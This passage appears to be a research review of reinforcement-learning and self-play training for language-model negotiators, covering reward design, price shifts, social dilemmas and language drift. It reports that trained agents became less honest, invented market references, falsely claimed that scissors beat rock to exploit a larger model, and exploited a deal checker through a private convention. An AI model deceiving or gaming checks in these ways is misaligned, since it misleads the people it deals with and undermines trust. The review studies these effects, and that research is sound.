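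The 8B seller's mistakes fit this account. When there was no surplus, it made a deal in 4% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. With o3-mini, the rates were 4%, 0.25% and 6.5%. The 14B seller made such deals in no more than 0.25% of negotiations at any stage, so the larger model may have been better at staying within its limit without a reward for doing so.

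But scoring a walkaway as zero can't fully explain why demands fell. Multiplying each deal rate by the surplus share gives the average share with failed negotiations counted as zero, which is close to what the last part of the reward measures.

| Learner | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 8B seller | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
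| 14B buyer | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 14B seller | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

After imitation, only the 14B seller was holding out too much, and it improved by closing more deals. The other three lost a third or more of their average surplus. A learner rewarded only for surplus should not have moved in this direction, even with a no-deal payoff of zero.

The other parts of the reward could have outweighed the loss. A buyer that accepts the first tolerable offer never rejects anything, so it can't later accept something worse than an offer it rejected. A buyer that holds out might do this, and lose 0.25 points. The 14B buyer's average surplus fell by only 0.11, so a moderate improvement in consistency would have made up for it. Long negotiations were also risky, because an attempt that exceeded the model's context limit earned zero for every part of the reward, including format. This happened in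 about 3% of attempts at the start of training.

The KL penalty pulled the models towards the version trained by imitation, which made high demands, yet most measures ended within two percentage points of the original, untrained model. Bergemann and colleagues also say the model learned to write valid commands during the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning, though imitation was supposed to have taught it that already. Perhaps the models quickly lost what they had learned by imitation, for reasons that had little to do with prices. Comparing the four parts of the reward before and after reinforcement learning would help settle this.

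Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals at a loss, a wider range of training opponents, and a schedule that teaches the model to respect its limit before it learns to maximise surplus. The penalty should reduce the number of losing deals, but it would not necessarily restore the higher demands, since it would not apply to deals that give the model a small share of a real surplus.

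### Lower anchors and slower concessions

Hua and colleagues also used imitation followed by reinforcement learning for haggling, but in their study reinforcement learning made the buyer even tougher. Their method, SocialRL, uses an older algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses a second network to predict the reward from the conversation so far and favours moves that turn out better than predicted, instead of comparing several attempts.

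On the Craigslist task, the buyer has a target price and the seller has a list price. The buyer's reward is 1 for paying the target or less, and 0 for paying the list price or making no deal. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, a price of $242 would earn 0.5. There is no reward for format.

Reinforcement learning alone didn't improve the original model on this task, because it almost never tried a low opening offer and so never found out that one could work. Imitation supplied the missing behaviour. Hua and colleagues report the average offers as fractions of the gap between the target and the list price. For the $275 item, they correspond to these amounts:

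| Stage | Opening offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The buyer had learned most of its low opening by imitation. Reinforcement learning lowered the opening a little further and lowered the second offer more, from $189 to $161. The reward was the same for any price at or below the $209 target, so the buyer gained nothing directly by paying less. The low offers were useful only as anchors, and by the fourth offer the average had risen back to the target.

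In one pair of negotiations over this item, the untrained buyer opened at $209 but paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and bought the item for $190. Across all test negotiations, the average reward on this task rose from 0.318 to 0.583. GPT-5.5, without special training, scored 0.746.

The buyer's wording changed along with the prices. Before training, 53% of its messages mentioned its target price. After imitation, only 1% did, and 30% referred to market prices or comparable items. The buyer invented some of these references, because it had no information about other prices. Reinforcement learning added phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit". Hua and colleagues find them in 13% of messages by one count, while a broader measure of firm language rose from 3% to 23%. If the buyer can still make another offer after a "final offer", the phrase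 doesn't bind it and may work only until sellers learn to ignore it.

In a second haggling task, Marketplace, the buyer knows its own reservation price. Training lowered its average opening offer from 96% of that price to 36% and raised its average surplus, with failures counted as zero, from 0.174 to 0.838. Before training, 62% of its opening messages revealed its reservation price or stated its budget, and training almost eliminated this. The reward was zero both for a deal above the reservation price and for no deal, so it also failed to distinguish a loss from walking away. However, Marketplace always has a surplus to divide, so the buyer never faced a hopeless negotiation that it needed to leave.

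The tougher haggling learned on one price task carried over to the other. A model trained only on Craigslist scored 0.491 on Marketplace, up from 0.174. It did no better than the original model at dividing books, hats and balls, where the useful skill is finding out what the other party values.

Harder bargaining had different effects on agreement in other tasks. In the item-division game, failures to agree fell from 4.5% after imitation to 0.5% after reinforcement learning. In a task where the agent arranges meetings for its user, agreement fell from 92% to 74%, but the share of negotiations that secured the user's best available time rose from 16% to 38%. The 92% and 16% figures come from a model already trained on Marketplace. As in haggling, failing to reach a deal earned zero in the meeting task. A meeting at the user's worst available time also earned zero, so the agent lost no reward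 by refusing that time.

To study what a negotiator needs to know about its counterpart, Hua and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write demonstrations that include a guess at what the counterpart wants and a prediction of how it will respond to the next move. Models that imitated these demonstrations averaged 0.552 on Craigslist, versus 0.445 for models that imitated only the moves. Across the trained models, better predictions of the counterpart's next move correlated with better deals, but better guesses about its preferences did not. This fits best-response theory, in which the best demand depends on how likely the counterpart is to accept each offer, whatever its reasons.

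The paper doesn't name the training opponents, which makes its results harder to interpret. An opening offer at 36% of the buyer's limit may work well against a language model that keeps bargaining after a low offer, but poorly against a seller who takes offence.

### Several buyers at once

A negotiator with other partners waiting can demand more. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller for this situation. The seller negotiates with several buyers in separate conversations, and no buyer can see the others' offers. Only the seller learns. Each buyer opens with an offer, and the seller then decides whom to answer. The seller has a message limit for each buyer, and its total limit is too low to use the full allowance with all of them.

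Suppose the seller's cost is $50 and three buyers have budgets of $60, $80 and $120. Their opening offers are $52, $70 and $55, respectively. A seller that pursues the highest opening offer can get at most $80. To do better, it has to use some messages to test whether the buyer who offered $55 would go higher, which leaves fewer for negotiating the final price.

General-purpose models tended to concentrate on the highest early bid. The trained seller learned to ask high prices to find out which buyers had more to spend. Its reward was based on the deal's surplus, with a penalty for offering or accepting a price below cost. The researchers report that it earned substantially more than leading models and that its approach also worked with unfamiliar bargaining styles and budgets.

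Here a high demand may raise the price, as in ordinary haggling, and a refusal also helps the seller decide where to send its remaining messages. The deal rate with any one buyer is therefore a poor measure of this seller, because it should lose most of the buyers it talks to, provided that it closes a deal with a good one.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Learner | Other party | Reward for no deal | Reward for a loss | Effect of reinforcement learning on demands |
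|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one buyer and one seller | Qwen3-30B buyer, no imitation stage | Frozen copy of the same model | 0 | −1 | Much higher |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 14B in both roles, after imitation | GPT-4.1 | 0, plus up to 1.5 for format and consistency | Same as no deal | Back to the original level |
| Hua and colleagues, haggling tasks | Qwen3-4B buyer, after imitation | Not named | 0 | Same as no deal | Higher |
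| Liu and colleagues, several buyers | Language-model seller | Several buyers that do not learn | No surplus earned | Penalty | Higher |

The no-deal payoff can't explain why reinforcement learning made some negotiators tougher and others softer, because all three studies with one buyer and one seller set the outcome part of the reward to zero when talks failed. The negotiators' behavior before reinforcement learning explains some of the difference. Liu and colleagues' buyer initially opened near its budget and had plenty of room to demand more, while the models in Bergemann and colleagues' study had already learned to hold out. Yet Hua and colleagues' buyer also started with low opening offers and became tougher, so reinforcement learning after imitation doesn't always soften a negotiator.

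The share of the reward that depended on price is a more likely explanation for the differences in results. Hua and colleagues rewarded their buyer only for the outcome, and Liu and colleagues added only penalties for breaking the rules. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, a model could earn 60% of the maximum reward without capturing any surplus. This explanation fits the results, but the studies also used different algorithms, opponents and products. Model size and learning rate could also matter, and Tabacof and Joglekar varied both when they trained sellers.

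How the reward treats losses has a clearer effect. With a penalty of 1 point, Liu and colleagues' buyer exceeded its budget 0.1% of the time, down from 10%. With no penalty, reinforcement learning brought back the losing deals that imitation had almost eliminated in the 8B seller. The 14B seller rarely made such deals in the first place, so the penalty probably matters most for weaker models. Repeating Bergemann and colleagues' second stage without the format and consistency points, and without changing anything else, could show whether those points also lowered demands.

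## Training both sides at once

When the opponent is frozen, researchers can attribute any change in a negotiation to the learner. Liu and colleagues held their seller constant for this reason, and Tabacof and Joglekar gave their frozen buyer no reward. Bergemann and colleagues also wanted to avoid the useless habits that two learners can develop together. But if many companies train negotiators, those negotiators will meet others that are also learning, and no theorem guarantees that self-play in bargaining leads to a good outcome.

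Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the same model first in one role at a time and then in both roles together, so their study gives the most direct evidence of what changes when both sides learn.

### Four states of knowledge

The model is Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off to save money. The buyer and seller submit prices and messages simultaneously, for up to four rounds in training. In some negotiations both sides know both reservation prices, in others only the seller or only the buyer knows both, and in the rest each side knows only its own.

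An agent that isn't told the other side's limit still knows the range it comes from. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. There is always a surplus, so the agents never need to walk away. Both sides can accept $2.10 whatever their limits are, so even two uninformed agents can always find a deal.

In single-role training, the opponent is a frozen, untrained copy, and each role trains only in negotiations where it alone knows both limits. In joint training, one set of weights plays both roles under all four conditions. The reward is the learner's share of the surplus, zero if there is no deal, and negative if the learner makes a deal at a loss. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran each experiment with GRPO and with a variant called CISPO, which limits the size of updates differently.

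### Training one side

Single-role training moved prices far in the learner's favour. The table shows changes relative to the untrained model under the information condition used in training. Prices are fractions of the surplus, so if the surplus is $1, a change of −0.45 means the buyer pays 45 cents less. The honesty scale runs from 0 to 4.

| Trained role | Algorithm | Change in price | Change in the learner's honesty score |
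|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

The trained sellers also lost deals. The deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and by 28 with CISPO.

The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so the average buyer lost money by trading. The price is halfway between the two offers, and a deal requires the bid to be at least as high as the ask, so this is possible only if the frozen buyer bids above its own limit. The seller had learned to profit from a weak model's mistakes. The size of the buyer's loss is less certain, because a price rise of 0.47 should reduce the buyer's share of a completed deal by 0.47, but the paper gives a fall of 0.66.

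GPT-5.2 scored each transcript for honesty, given both sides' true limits. A score of 0 means an outright lie about the agent's limit, 1 means misleading claims, 2 means withholding information without misleading, and higher scores mean disclosing more than the agent's interests require. The untrained model scored about 2, so training moved it part of the way towards misleading claims. The reward has no term for honesty. Misleading messages presumably became more common because negotiations containing them earned higher rewards.

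Some of the fall in honesty scores may come from the judge, GPT-5.2, perhaps because it scores both sides lower when the bargaining is harder. When only the buyer was trained, the untrained seller's score also fell by about 0.1. The trained buyer's score fell about three times as much, so the judge can't explain the whole fall.

A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked sixteen experiments by honesty in almost the same order as GPT-5.2, with a correlation of 0.98. The judges are much less reliable on individual negotiations. One of the researchers rated 20 negotiations and gave the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27% of the time, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5. The human ratings were lower on average than those of every model judge. The direction of the change in honesty is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

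### Training buyer and seller together

Joint training did not lead to an even split. The next table shows how prices in completed deals changed when the jointly trained model played one role against the untrained model, and when it played both roles. Each cell gives the GRPO result, then the CISPO result.

| Roles played by the trained model | Both know both limits | Only seller knows both | Only buyer knows both | Each knows its own |
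|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | −0.03, −0.06 | −0.08, −0.12 | −0.01, −0.05 | −0.05, −0.09 |
| Seller | +0.12, +0.11 | +0.09, +0.09 | +0.23, +0.24 | +0.18, +0.27 |
| Both | +0.07, +0.06 | +0.01, −0.04 | +0.19, +0.22 | +0.15, +0.23 |

The same trained model negotiates a lower price as the buyer and a higher one as the seller, but it usually moves the price much more as the seller. When it plays both roles, the price rises in seven of the eight cases and falls slightly in the other. One of the seven rises is too small to distinguish from chance.

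The largest shifts came when the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, a condition in which standard theory would favour the informed buyer. In a smaller test of this condition, the seller took 69% of the surplus when both models were untrained, 82% after joint training with GRPO and 87% after joint training with CISPO.

One possible reason for the tilt is that the untrained Qwen3-8B already favoured the seller, whose share ranged from 56% to 69% across the four conditions. In the demand game, learners tend to keep whatever division their early experience supports, and a seller that starts ahead may stay ahead. Both algorithms started from the same model, so their agreement doesn't show that joint training favours sellers in general. The shift was also smaller for expensive goods. When each side knew only its own limit, joint training with GRPO raised prices by 0.15 for goods costing up to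 $10 and by 0.04 for goods costing $1,000 to $10,000.

A negotiation over salt illustrates the tilt. The buyer's limit is $6.17 and the seller's is $4.52. The untrained buyer bids its full limit in the first round, and the deal closes at $5.84. After joint training with CISPO, the buyer opens at $5.50 and the seller at $7.00, while both send bland messages about finding a fair price. They close in the second round at $6.50, which is 33 cents above the buyer's limit.

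Joint training lowered sellers' honesty more than buyers'. When each side knew only its own limit and both used the trained weights, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's score hardly changed with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO. The judge also rated the buyers as about 0.15 points more trusting, which is unhelpful against a less honest seller.

### Fewer deals and less total surplus

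Every deal divides the whole surplus, so total welfare depends only on the deal rate. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report in their main text that joint self-play cut welfare by up to 0.14, but the detailed results in their appendix show that loss for a jointly trained seller facing an untrained buyer. With the CISPO-trained weights on both sides, welfare fell by about 0.08 when each side knew only its own limit. When only the buyer knew both limits, welfare fell by about 0.07, as the deal rate dropped from 90% to 83%.

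The way the algorithm processed rewards may have contributed to the lost deals. Before each update, Miceli-Barone and colleagues replaced the rewards from 16 attempts at a scenario with their ranks, from worst to best. Ranking keeps one extreme result from dominating the update, but it also discards how far a failure's reward fell below the others.

Suppose half the attempts make a moderate demand that always earns 0.50. The other half make a slightly higher demand, which is accepted 60% of the time and earns 0.55 if accepted and nothing otherwise. The higher demand averages only 0.33, but it beats the moderate demand in 60% of comparisons. It therefore has the better average rank, and training on ranks reinforces it. A learner trained this way can lose deals that a learner trained on the rewards would keep.

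Miceli-Barone and colleagues repeated buyer training without ranks. The price then fell by 0.37 with GRPO and 0.40 with CISPO, slightly less than before. With CISPO, honesty fell only half as much as before. They didn't repeat joint training without ranks, so it is unclear how many of its lost deals the ranking caused.

### What happens without messages

A trained agent can get a better price by being persuasive or by making tougher offers. To separate the two, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages at test time, without retraining, so that each agent saw only the other's prices. The table gives the seller's share of the surplus in completed deals, calculated from their price figures. In rows with one trained role, the untrained model plays the other.

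| Agents | Who knows both limits | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both untrained | Buyer | 69% | 72% |
| Buyer trained with GRPO | Buyer | 35% | 35% |
| Buyer trained with CISPO | Buyer | 28% | 49% |
| Both untrained | Seller | 61% | 61% |
| Seller trained with GRPO | Seller | 94% | 97% |
| Seller trained with CISPO | Seller | 103% | 102% |
| Joint training with GRPO | Buyer | 82% | 81% |
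| Joint training with CISPO | Buyer | 87% | 86% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that buyer training exploits the text channel, but the evidence is mixed. Without messages, the CISPO buyer lost about 20% of the surplus but still did much better than an untrained buyer without messages. The GRPO buyer lost nothing in the same condition. It did worse when both sides knew each other's limits, and the seller's share rose from 26% to 43%. Messages seem to add, in some conditions, to the advantage trained buyers get from their offers.

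Removing messages barely changed the sellers' prices, but they closed fewer deals. The CISPO seller's deal rate fell from 76% to 30% when only the seller knew both limits, and from 63% to 2.5% when only the buyer did. Friendly messages apparently kept buyers bidding against very high asking prices. However, the agents had trained with messages, so some of the deals could have failed because the format was unfamiliar.

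After joint training, the seller's advantage was almost the same with and without messages, so it comes from the offers. The bland messages in the salt example also suggest this.

All these training results come from one small model that negotiates without reasoning and meets each opponent only once. A model that reasoned before each offer might not bid above its limit, and sellers would then gain less from extreme asks.

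### Imitating the best self-play games

Liao and colleagues also had one model play both sides, but self-play barely changed how hard it bargained. They trained GPT-3.5 on its own above-average games, in which it negotiated with a copy of itself over books, hats and balls. At first it invented items, contradicted itself and reached a deal in only 6.8% of games.

| Reward | Partner | Average score before and after | Deal rate before and after |
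|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Copy of itself | 0.4, 5.8 | 6.8%, 96.4% |
| Own points | Person | 0.8, 4.9 | 13.3%, 76.5% |
| Both players' points | Copy of itself | 0.7, 12.1 | 6.8%, 91.0% |
| Both players' points | Person | 4.6, 11.6 | 32.7%, 64.0% |

The deal rates were measured before training and after ten rounds. The cooperative score with people peaked earlier, so the last row combines figures from different rounds.

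These gains with people are better evidence than most because the participants had money at stake. They earned $0.20 per point in the ordinary game, so refusing a deal worth 5 points cost them a dollar.

Almost all the improvement came from reaching more deals. In self-play with the ordinary reward, dividing the average score by the deal rate gives about 5.9 points per completed deal before training and 6.0 after. When the models negotiated with people, their scores tended to rise with the number of training rounds (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation disappeared when Liao and colleagues excluded failed negotiations.

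The selection rule helps explain this. When the average score is 0.4, any deal that earns a player a point is above average, so the first rounds teach the model how to complete a deal. Later, when the average is near 6, the rule keeps the winner's side of an 8–4 game and drops the loser's. This should favour tougher demands, but games with people showed little sign of them.

Training on ordinary data could produce much of the same skill. A model first trained on 300 human games averaged 4.8 points when playing with people. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. When the starting data came from GPT-4 instead, the score rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then fell to 3.6.

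Liao and colleagues expected other training methods to achieve more, and newer work with reinforcement learning has changed the terms of deals as well as their number. The starting model may matter as much as the method. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' conditions, untrained Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 90% of its negotiations. A model like this can gain little reward by reaching agreement more often, so most of what it could still gain would come from taking a larger share.

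The two studies also differ on honesty. In Liao and colleagues' training with the ordinary reward, the share of messages that GPT-4 judged inconsistent fell from 27% to 6%. But this measure combines lies about item values with impossible proposals and contradictions, which a model can stop making just by understanding the game better. The drop is therefore weak evidence that self-play made the model more honest.

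### Zero-sum rewards

Liao and colleagues' third reward was each player's own score minus the other's. With this reward, the model developed a strange convention with its copy. It learned to reach valid deals with the copy but failed to do so with GPT-4, and in early tests about 95% of its games with people ended without a deal.

The model had learned to write down the items its opponent should get instead of its own. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that she gets the book and both hats and he gets the three balls. A model playing Ann writes "three balls", and its copy playing Bob writes "one book and two hats". The lists add up to the whole pile, so the program accepts the deal, even though each player receives the other's items. A human playing Bob would also write "three balls", and the deal would fail.

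Liao and colleagues explain that this reward left few successful games to learn from, so a bad habit in those games could spread. They had also added to the training data games that ended in a valid agreement but scored zero. This gave the model more examples of matching lists, whether or not the lists reflected what the players had agreed.

A zero-sum reward doesn't always have this effect. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to play both sides of a trading game. The players exchange wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which they value differently. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a trade that benefits both players cannot raise both their rewards. The algorithm keeps a separate running average of rewards for each role, so that the model isn't credited for having the easier one.

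After training on this game alone, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model won 39% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 16% before. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 46% without self-play training. The Qwen model's skill transferred to an opponent it had not trained with, but the result is modest, and win rates don't measure how much it demanded or how many useful trades it refused.

### Ordinary joint training in social dilemmas

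In a **social dilemma**, each party gains by acting selfishly, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models against copies of themselves in three such games, each lasting ten rounds (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025).

One game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In another game, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each can see what the items are worth to the other.

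The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, while the other values each at 1. They exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them. If the player with the winning hand gets all ten coins, the players score 100 and 0, an average of 50. If both ask for all ten, they get five each and score 50 and 5, an average of 27.5.

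Unlike in Nash's demand game, excessive demands don't cause the deal to fail under this rule, so within a single round, asking for more coins never leaves a player with fewer. The only reason to hold back is that the other player may retaliate in a later round.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to greedy play in all three games. Some Qwen models briefly cooperated more during training and then stopped. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin.

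Piche and colleagues then kept training both agents together with the same algorithm, but rewarded each agent for the sum of both players' points. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 49.9 points, almost the maximum. But agents rewarded only for their own points exploited them easily, averaging 50.6 points to their 17.5.

### Advantage Alignment

**Advantage Alignment** is meant to produce agents that cooperate without being exploited. It takes into account that the other party responds to how the agent treats it. Ordinary training credits a move only for the learner's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. In round t, if A is the learner's advantage and B is the partner's, the credit is

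Aₜ + βγBₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ gives recent rounds more weight. If earlier rounds went well for the learner, the added term rewards moves that help the partner. If they went badly, it rewards moves that hurt the partner.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, the settings for the hats, books and balls game, and the learner makes a concession with an advantage of −1 for itself and 2 for its partner. If the learner's own advantage in the only previous round was 2, the added term is 0.9 × 2 × 1.8, or 3.24, so the total credit is 2.24 and training encourages the concession. If the previous advantage was −2, the total is −4.24 and training discourages it. Over many games, the learner can learn to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

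The method needs both players' rewards during training but not afterwards. Piche and colleagues also had the learner play about half its games against earlier versions of itself, so it couldn't adapt only to the latest version.

In Trust-and-Split, the three training methods gave these average scores per round:

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against an agent trained on its own points | That opponent's score |
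|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation and in return lost very little to greedy opponents. In the game without messages, they reached about 86% of the highest possible total. They exploited partners that always cooperated, averaging 134 points to their partners' 103.

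The added term was essential. Without it, every run became greedy, even when the agents still practised against earlier versions of themselves.

In a further test, one agent was frozen and a new one was trained to beat it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock, which made it seem to have the valuable hand. The larger model accepted the claim. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because cooperation earned it a higher reward.

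The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs still became greedy, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. The method also depends on repeated rounds with the same partner, whose past behaviour the agent can see. In most of the haggling experiments, buyer and seller meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later deal.

### Separating the reward from joint learning

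Greedy demands come mainly from the reward and the rules of the game. When Piche and colleagues trained agents together, the agents asked for everything under one reward and shared almost perfectly under the other. The agent trained against frozen GPT-OSS-120B also learned to exploit that model, so joint training isn't necessary for greedy demands.

Rewarding profit also seems to cause the fall in honesty. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, honesty fell whether or not the opponent was learning. When each side knew only its own limit, honesty fell more if only one side was trained. The seller's honesty score dropped by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO against a frozen buyer, about two to three times as much as in joint self-play.

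Training both sides at once may restrain their demands. When only the buyer knew both limits, single-role training lowered the price by about 0.45, while the jointly trained buyer lowered it by no more than 0.05 against an untrained seller. When only the seller knew them, single-role training raised the price by 0.35 to 0.47 and joint training by 0.09. Practising against opponents that were harder to exploit could explain the smaller shifts under joint training. But the joint runs also spread their practice over both roles and all four information conditions, and the tests used different sampling settings, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

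Joint learning explains the habit of writing down the opponent's items, which works only if both players do it. A frozen partner that followed the rules would have kept listing its own items, and the deals would have failed. The seller's advantage in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' joint training could be a similar convention, in which sellers ask for more and buyers have learned to accept it. Repeating the training from a model that initially favours buyers would help show whether the advantage comes from the starting model or from the seller's role.

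## Changes in the language of trained negotiators

When Lewis and colleagues trained both of their negotiating agents at the same time in 2017, the agents stopped using English the way people do. The reward counted only the points from the final deal, so a polite sentence and a string of repeated words earned the same reward if they led to the same deal. Because the other agent was also learning, it could adapt to the odd wording, and the reward gave neither agent a reason to return to ordinary English.

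Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a general version of this for models that reason in text before answering. A reward that depends only on the answer does not limit how far the reasoning can move from human language, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does. The proof covers single models solving problems, but a negotiator's messages are similar because they affect the reward only through the deal.

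A negotiator's language can go wrong in several ways. In a **private code**, the words carry information that the partner can use but an outsider can't read. A **repeated formula** is usually plain English, but the agent sends it whatever the situation, so the partner learns very little from it. A **misleading signal** is a message whose ordinary meaning is false, such as a buyer's claim that $30 is its limit when it can pay $56. Researchers can detect a repeated formula by counting distinct messages, but to find a misleading signal they have to compare the message with the agent's real limit or its next move.

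### The 2017 agents and the headlines

The best-known line from the agents whose language drifted is "i i can i i i everything else". *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, translates it as "I'll have three, and you have everything else." The fact-checking site Snopes quotes a similar explanation from Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, that repeating "the" five times, for instance, could mean wanting five copies of an item.

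If the agents used repetition to state quantities, they had a private code. But the researchers mention the drift only in passing in their 2017 paper and don't measure it. To show that the repetitions carried meaning, they would have had to vary the number of repetitions and see whether the partner divided the items differently. Repetition is also a common fault in language models, and The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) said the bots were "hardly speaking in a language". A code for quantities is still plausible because both agents score zero if their written answers conflict, so even selfish agents need to be clear about who gets what.

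Many newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the agents down. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017), for example, said the company had abandoned an experiment after two programs seemed to chat in a language only they understood. Mike Lewis told Snopes that there was no panic and that the project continued. The group did stop the runs in which the agents drifted, but it did so because it wanted bots that could talk to people, not for the reason the headlines gave. It then changed the training. The talk of a new language came partly from Facebook, which said in its announcement that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating".

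Lewis and colleagues froze one agent and mixed imitation updates into the other's reinforcement learning. They then checked the learner's **perplexity** on human messages, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The imitation model scored 5.47, meaning it was as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among about five and a half equally likely ones. After reinforcement learning the score was 5.86, so the typical probability the model gave to the next human word fell from about 18% to 17%.

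Lewis and colleagues point out that this may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. To support this, they ranked 2,083 human messages by how likely each agent was to choose them, and recorded the rank of the message the person had actually sent. The average rank was 522 for the imitation model, 518 after reinforcement learning, and 844 when the imitation model planned ahead. Planning doesn't change the weights, so the model hadn't lost any of its English and was choosing different messages because they led to better deals.

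The toughest agent tends to write "I agree" before making a counter-offer, which is misleading even though the English is good. Perplexity on human messages can't reveal this habit, because that measure doesn't use anything the agent wrote.

### Choosing moves instead of words

He et al. found that reinforcement learning on individual words could leave an agent repeating a few sentences. They trained agents to haggle over Craigslist items against a frozen imitation model. When the agent was rewarded for getting a good price, its three most common sentences made up 81.6% of its messages. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. When it was rewarded for fairness or for long conversations, three sentences made up everything it wrote.

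The solution was to separate strategy from wording. A set of rules first turns each incoming message into a simple move, such as proposing $150. A trained network then chooses one of fewer than ten types of move for the reply, and a price if the move needs one. Finally, a program looks up a human-written sentence that fits the move and the conversation so far, and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the choice of move, so it can't damage the sentences.

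People recruited on Mechanical Turk then negotiated with each version and rated how reasonable and human its behaviour was, from 1 to 5.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Deal rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 91% |
| Imitation of human moves | 3.3 | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning on words | 1.7 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning on moves | 2.8 | 22% |
| Imitation of moves, with prices set by rules | 3.6 | 75% |

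Separating strategy from language generation made the trained agent sound much more human, but it still refused to compromise and closed even fewer deals. He He and colleagues blame a simulated partner that gave in too easily, the same problem as in the 2017 work.

The training reward was 1 for a deal at the target price and −1 for no deal. Both price-seeking agents averaged 1.00 with people, but that average apparently counts only completed deals. With failures included, the move-based agent's average would be about −0.56, compared with −0.11 for the agent that only imitated human moves. The heavy no-deal penalty had little effect because negotiations with the frozen partner rarely ended without a deal. The agent in the last row did better with a simple rule. It split the difference whenever it made a counter-offer, and people agreed to a deal three times out of four.

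The comparison is somewhat unfair to word-level training, because He et al. trained their word-based agents without the imitation updates that Lewis et al. had used in 2017 to preserve their agent's English.

### Learning over hidden actions

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) kept those updates in their word-level agent, but its language still collapsed. They compared it with a model that learns its own set of moves from human dialogues. Before each reply, this model picks one of 20 values for each of ten hidden variables, which allows about ten trillion combinations. A second network turns the combination into a sentence. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of hidden values, so it assigns credit to a handful of turns instead of hundreds of words.

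Both agents divided books, hats and balls with a simulated partner. Each cell gives the result before and after reinforcement learning.

| Agent chooses | Perplexity | Distinct replies | Points | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5.23, 8.23 | 109, 5 | 3.75, 7.61 | 59%, 86% |
| Hidden actions | 5.35, 6.14 | 58, 202 | 2.65, 7.27 | 41%, 87% |

The word-level agent earned slightly more points than the hidden-action agent, using only five different replies across all the test scenarios. It had learned to ask for the hat and ball several times, which made the simulated partner give in. The hidden-action agent earned its points by asking about preferences, varying its offers and insisting on the most important items.

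Zhao and colleagues' word-level agent trained with the same mix of updates as Lewis and colleagues' 2017 agent, but its perplexity rose by 3 points, compared with 0.4 for the earlier agent. Zhao and colleagues used a different network, and the two groups may have stopped training at different points. Whatever the cause, mixing in imitation doesn't reliably prevent an agent from repeating a formula. Zhao and colleagues didn't test either of their agents with people, so the results don't show whether more varied messages lead to more deals with human partners.

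In another task, the agents had to give travellers information, such as train times. The word-level agent's perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11, and its replies became unreadable strings of train numbers and places. A program scored the replies by checking only whether they contained the right details. No partner had to understand them, so the strings weren't a private code. The hidden-action agent passed this check equally often, about 79% of the time, and its perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22.

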